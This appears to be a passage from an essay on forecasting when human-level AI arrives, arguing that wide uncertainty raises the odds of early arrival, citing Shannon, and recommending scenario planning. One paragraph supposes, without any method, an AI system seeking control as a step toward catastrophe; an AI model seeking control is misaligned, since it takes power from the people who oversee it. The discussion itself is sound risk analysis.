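Greater uncertainty makes both early and late arrival more likely, though critics sometimes treat it as a reason to expect late arrival and low risk. Suppose an enthusiast expects human-level AI in 4 years and a sceptic expects it in 24, and each is 90 per cent confident of being right to within a factor of 1.5. The enthusiast then sees less than a 1 per cent chance of waiting more than eight years, and the sceptic sees less than a 1 per cent chance of a wait shorter than that. If both widen their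 margin to a factor of four, the size of the error in Simon's chess prediction, still with 90 per cent confidence, the enthusiast's chance of the longer wait rises to about 21 per cent and the sceptic's chance of the shorter one to about 10 per cent. These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

A critic who says nobody can predict AI should also accept a substantial chance that it arrives soon. Shannon made a similar point in 1963, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes. He thought prophets were more often too conservative than too bold, because they extend the past in a straight line and can't foresee sudden changes. For example, he wrote, they predict faster trains and overlook aeroplanes.

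The same caution applies to whether a machine would seek control and whether it would succeed. It counts as strongly against near-certainty that nothing will go wrong as it does against Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster. A wide range is a more honest way to express this uncertainty than a 50 per cent chance for every step, and it should narrow only as evidence about each step comes in. Three steps at 50 per cent would produce a 12.5 per cent risk of catastrophe from ignorance alone, which is the kind of figure Gold objects to.

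Sarma and colleagues suggest that people who have to plan before that happens should prepare for several possible futures instead of arguing about the most likely year, and decide in advance what evidence would change their plans. One of their examples is AI that can complete a several-week software project on its own, which would require anyone still expecting a long wait to reconsider.
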